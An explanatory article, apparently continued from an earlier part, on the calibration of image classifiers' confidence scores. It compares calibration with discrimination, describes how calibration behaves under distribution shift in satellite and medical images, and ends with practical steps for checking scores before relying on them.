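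Errors can cancel between classes in the same way. If the scores are too high for willows, someone who photographs mostly willows will get much worse calibration than the reliability diagram for all classes shows.

*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a 2026 blog post from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, explains why researchers don't require the right probability for every image. To check that probability, they would need to see many outcomes for the same input. For a rain forecast, that would mean replaying the same day many times to see how often it rained.

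### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A company deciding which labels to review needs scores that are higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and calibration doesn't measure it. The post's example is an image classifier that is right half the time, with four different sets of confidence scores. The second set gives every prediction the same score, while the other three each divide the predictions into two equal groups.

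| Scores for the two groups | Accuracy of the two groups | Calibrated? | Accuracy if only the higher group is accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | Yes | 60% | 0.60 |
| 50% for all | 50% | Yes | No higher group | 0.50 |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes | 80% | 0.80 |
| 90% and 70% | 80% and 20% | No, overconfident | 80% | 0.80 |

The last column, calculated here from the other figures, gives a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The overconfident scores in the last row distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones as well as the calibrated scores above them do, and better than the other two sets.

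Correcting confidence scores after training does little to improve discrimination. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves that no correction that keeps the scores in the same order can improve the AUROC, and concludes that calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. Across six tests in *CRS-Bench* (2026), which evaluates networks that analyse medical images, corrections such as temperature scaling cut the ECE by 54% to 77%, but changed the AUROC for telling the classes apart by only about 0.001.

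*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that with more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how images rank by confidence. Suppose a ten-class network gives one image a top logit that is 1.5 above the second-highest and far above the rest. For another image, the top logit is 3.7 above all nine others. Both get a confidence of 82%. With a temperature of 2, the first falls to 68% and the second to 41%, because the second image has nine small probabilities that all grow. A threshold could now separate the two images, which it couldn't before. The paper reports that the resulting improvements are small, and that histogram binning and vector scaling consistently make discrimination worse.

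### The case for calibration

According to the post, someone with labelled images from where the classifier will be used can choose a threshold without calibrated scores, by trying several and keeping the one with the lowest cost. Calibration becomes valuable when no such labels exist. If the scores are calibrated, the mean confidence estimates the accuracy, and the company can calculate the expected cost of any threshold from unlabelled images.

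The table of four classifiers also shows what can go wrong without labels. Someone who wants 80% accuracy and trusts the overconfident scores in the last row would accept every prediction, because the scores average 80%, but would get only 50% accuracy. The post's longer example is a bank that rejects loan applicants whose predicted risk of default is too high. With a calibrated model, the bank can set a nearly optimal limit before it has any repayment data. The bank would lend too little if the model exaggerated the risk and too much if the model understated it.

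The post criticises Guo and colleagues for using self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as reasons to calibrate, since both examples depend on spotting individual mistakes. The criticism is fair but incomplete. A self-driving car also needs a threshold for deciding when to rely on its other sensors, and it has no labels for setting that threshold as it drives. It therefore needs scores that are calibrated and that separate mistakes from correct predictions.

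There is also some evidence that better-calibrated scores are more useful for deciding which predictions to reject. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined MedFuse, a model that uses several kinds of patient data to predict 25 clinical conditions. The researchers rejected the model's least confident predictions and measured its performance on the rest. For conditions with low and balanced calibration errors, performance improved steadily as they rejected more. It tended to be worse for conditions with a higher calibration error among patients who had the condition. This is a correlation, and a rare condition could well be harder both to calibrate and to detect. It is still a good reason to check calibration separately for each class, especially the rarer one.

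### Newer and larger models

Networks trained only on CIFAR still give very high scores. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 99.999% for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. With the rule above, the company would accept at least half of all labels almost wherever it set the threshold. A ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a set with 200 classes had a median of 99.96%. *ADS-C* concludes from this that overconfidence depends on a model's quality and not on the number of classes. But the medians can't show how overconfident the networks are without the accuracy of the same predictions, and larger comparisons don't support the idea that better models are generally more overconfident.

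*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Most had been trained on a large collection of images before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the ResNet and DenseNet that Guo and colleagues had tested on ImageNet four years earlier. The best were vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions (the sliding filters of a ResNet). Their advantage remained after temperature scaling, so a better average confidence doesn't fully explain it.

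Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE, as in the 2017 experiments, but they also made fewer mistakes. The amount of pretraining data hardly affected calibration. For one ResNet from the BiT family, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with 1.3 million pretraining images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major influence on calibration, but they don't claim to have established this.

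A more accurate model can be more useful than a better calibrated one, even when the user relies on confidence scores to decide which predictions to reject. In a comparison of two BiT models, one had an error rate eight percentage points lower and the other had an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.9 points lower. The user could reject the least confident predictions. Each rejection carried a fixed penalty, and each mistake carried a penalty 1 to 100 times as large. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty at every ratio, as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of the images.

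This advice is useful, but it is of little help with thresholds like 0.9. The comparison fixed the share of images that the user rejected, so the result depended on each model's accuracy and the order of its scores. If all of a model's scores were ten points too high, the user would still reject the same images, and the overconfidence would not affect the model's result.

Some slightly later models, including ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers, while BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained by predicting hidden parts of images. They make fewer mistakes than an older ResNet-50, vision transformer or Swin Transformer, but have a higher ECE. Temperature scaling and similar corrections remove much of this calibration error. Without correction, the company with a threshold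 of 0.9 would review some images needlessly, but it would not make extra mistakes.

The underconfidence may come from how people train these models. Modern training recipes often combine heavy data augmentation with softened labels, and the CIFAR experiments showed that softened labels can push confidence below accuracy. But the models differ in training recipe, pretraining data and architecture, so the results don't identify the cause.

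The ImageNet pattern doesn't carry over to medical images. Four network types, all pretrained on ImageNet-style photographs, were fine-tuned on breast ultrasound (780 images), chest X-rays (5,586), skin lesions (10,015) and retinal scans (109,309). ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate and better calibrated than the vision transformer and BEiT on all four sets. The usual link between more mistakes and a higher ECE also returned. So someone choosing a model for X-rays can't rely on its calibration on ImageNet.

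In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test, using satellite and aerial images. They trained a linear classifier on the features from each of 16 fixed encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. On clean test images from four data sets, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images averaged 84.7% accuracy and an ECE of 3.4%, compared with 83.9% and 3.8% for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Good pretrained features can evidently give fairly good calibration without any correction.

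However, when Lehmann and colleagues cut the training data for the linear classifiers, calibration was still worst with the smallest share, 1%, which is 26 images for ten classes in their smallest dataset. This fits the results for logistic regression, where overconfidence grows with the number of features per training example. The encoders' accuracy ranking was fairly similar with 1% and 75% of the data (a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order), but their ECE ranking changed much more (0.28). An encoder that is well calibrated with many labelled images may therefore not be the best choice for someone with few.

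### When the images change

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model is used on and those it was trained on. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or when clouds cover part of a satellite photograph. Accuracy usually falls, so users need to know whether confidence falls with it.

Lehmann and colleagues added artificial clouds, motion blur and sensor noise to their test images at five levels of severity. The table gives averages over the four data sets.

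| Test images | Accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite pretraining | ECE, everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 3% | 4% |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 17% | 7% |
| Clouds, level 3 | 34% | 40% | 24% |
| Clouds, level 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | 69% | 43% |

Nearly all of this error was overconfidence. With level 3 clouds, accuracy fell by 50 points, but mean confidence was still about 69%. The encoders pretrained on satellite images did worse in every condition, although they should have been more suitable. Their features changed less when the researchers degraded the images, and Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this may have given the classifier less sign that anything was wrong. The encoder Panopticon also had features that changed little, yet it made the fewest overconfident mistakes of this kind.

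Sending uncertain images to a reviewer didn't solve the problem. On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% raised the accuracy of the rest, but this benefit shrank towards zero as the images got worse. Lehmann and colleagues also found that mistakes made with more than 90% confidence, on the images whose features had moved most, made up 9.9% of the degraded test images. At a cost of 10 each, these alone would cost the company 0.99 per image, about as much as reviewing everything.

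Scores don't always lose their usefulness in this way. In *CRS-Bench*, two encoders for skin images still separated the classes well on degraded images, although their ECE rose by 9 and 11 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the ECE never rose by more than about 4 points. If the scores keep their order, labelled images from the new conditions are enough to find a new threshold, but no threshold will work well if that order is lost, as it was with the heavily clouded satellite images.

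The reliability of a confidence score also depends on how damaged the image is and on the type and size of the model. Minderer and colleagues tested their classifiers on ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet's test images with blur, pixelation and other faults. Error and expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose with the severity of the damage, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other model families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images, but their calibration worsened less on damaged ones.

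### How a correction can make matters worse

Temperature scaling uses only images from before the change. In the satellite tests, the researchers fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, which contained no information about clouds. The correction didn't help with level 3 clouds. It raised the average ECE from 40.0% to 40.3% for the encoders with satellite pretraining and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the others.

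Temperature scaling can do harm when a model starts out underconfident. For example, a hypothetical two-class network gives every familiar image a confidence of 82% and gets 90% of them right. A temperature of 0.69 raises the confidence to 90%. If the camera then gets dirty and accuracy falls, the same temperature can make the network more overconfident than it would have been without the correction.

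| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before correction | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| From the dirty camera | 75% | 74% | 82% |

Before correction, the network's underconfidence happened to offset the drop in accuracy on the new images, so its signed gap there was only −1 point. After correction, the gap was +7 points.

On damaged ImageNet images, the ECE of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA before correction falls as the damage gets worse, even though the models make more mistakes. The corrections also become less reliable. Correction raised EVA's ECE even on ImageNet-V2, a new set of ordinary photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. On ImageNet-A, whose 7,500 photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong, correction raised the ECE of a newer model whose ECE it had lowered on ImageNet-V2. It lowered the ECE of the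 older ResNet and vision transformer on both sets. The newer models still usually had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones, so these results are a reason to test a correction on new images, not to give up on newer models.

### Combinations that held up

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, ran the broadest comparison of methods. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks with natural changes in the images, such as new mammography scanners, different stains on tissue samples, wildlife cameras in new places, and sketches in place of photographs. They combined five ways of training, including label smoothing, an entropy penalty and focal loss, with ten corrections applied after training.

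Without any later correction to the confidence scores, training with both label smoothing (ε = 0.05) and an entropy penalty (β = 0.1) gave the best calibration on changed images. For networks trained from random starting weights, this combination gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks. On two sets of everyday photographs, its ECE was half that of ordinary cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone. When the researchers corrected the scores after training, no training method was consistently better than cross-entropy. This supports the earlier CIFAR evidence that regularising for calibration adds little if a correction follows.

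The most effective correction for a single network used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten held-out images, and gave each texture photograph a target that spread the probability evenly over all the classes. They then fitted the temperature as usual. This worked at least as well as a more complicated method designed for distribution shift, even on medical images, which look nothing like the textures.

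At least for temperature scaling, the reason is probably that the loss on a texture image is lowest when all the probabilities are equal, so adding such images can only raise the temperature. This makes the network less confident about every image. That helps when accuracy has fallen, but it can make the network underconfident on familiar images, and the ECE on those images rose on several tasks.

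Averages of three networks needed different treatment:

| Setting | Best choice for changed images | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no later correction | Label smoothing with an entropy penalty | Often worse calibration on familiar images |
| One network, corrected afterwards | Temperature scaling with texture images | Sometimes worse calibration on familiar images |
| Several networks, averaged | Ordinary temperature scaling of each one before averaging | Worse on familiar images than scaling the average |

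Rahaman and Thiery recommended averaging the networks in an ensemble before calibrating, rather than after. The two results are compatible because averaging calibrated networks lowers confidence, which is harmful on familiar images but useful on changed ones, where single networks are overconfident. Adding textures as well often lowered confidence too far.

Starting from a large pretrained model helped more consistently than any particular loss. Networks fine-tuned from models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were substantially better calibrated on changed images than those trained from random weights. To check that this wasn't an effect of size, the researchers compared the same vision transformer with and without pretraining, and the pretrained version was better calibrated. This is consistent with the finding that the amount of pretraining data hardly matters, because that finding came from comparing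 1.3 million images with 300 million, not pretraining with none.

Averaging several fine-tuned networks gave the best results overall. It also costs the most, since every image has to go through each network.

Xie and colleagues reported that their training method, which tries to preserve the uncertainty a network has early in training, had a lower ECE than most rivals on damaged CIFAR images at every level of damage. Roschewitz and colleagues warn, however, that results on artificial damage don't always hold for natural changes. They tested a method designed for distribution shift, which adjusts the temperature according to how unusual an image is. It improved calibration greatly on mammograms, changed it little on many tasks and worsened it on some.

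### Checking the scores before relying on them

Since neither the training method nor a later correction guarantees good scores on new images, users need to check them where they will use them:

1. **Label a random sample from the place of use.** If 500 of the images have scores above the threshold and about 90% of their labels are right, the margin of error on that accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points. The images shouldn't be the ones used to fit the temperature.
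2. **Draw a reliability diagram with the number of images in each bin.** The part near the threshold matters most. For the company with a threshold of 0.9, a large error at 40% confidence changes nothing, because those images go to a reviewer anyway.
3. **Report the signed gap as well as the ECE.** The sign shows whether to expect extra mistakes or needless reviews. If the ECE is much larger than the gap, the overconfident and underconfident parts that *V-ECE* separates are more informative than either number.
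4. **Check the classes separately.** Grouping images by predicted class matches what the user sees, and grouping them by true class can reveal a rare class that the network keeps missing. With 100 images and 90% accuracy, the margin is about six points, so small differences between classes mean little.
5. **Check whether low scores pick out the mistakes.** *ShiftGuard* (2026) measures the error rate among the most confident 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the predictions. If it hardly changes, sending the least confident images for review won't help much, however good the calibration is.
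6. **Repeat the check after any change.** That includes a new camera, more training images, a different amount of weight decay or label smoothing, and a new version of the network. The temperature needs refitting too.

A likely change in the data is also worth testing before it happens. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) does this with CIFAR-100, training networks to recognise the 20 superclasses from 60 of the 100 classes and testing them on the other 40. For example, a network might learn what a tree is from maples, oaks and palms, and then have to classify a willow.

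The satellite classifiers stayed confident while their accuracy collapsed, so a steady mean confidence between checks doesn't show that the scores can still be trusted. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking at the network's features instead, for example by measuring how far each new image is from the nearest training images. They haven't shown that this leads to better confidence scores, but an unusually large number of distant images would be a good reason to label a new sample early.
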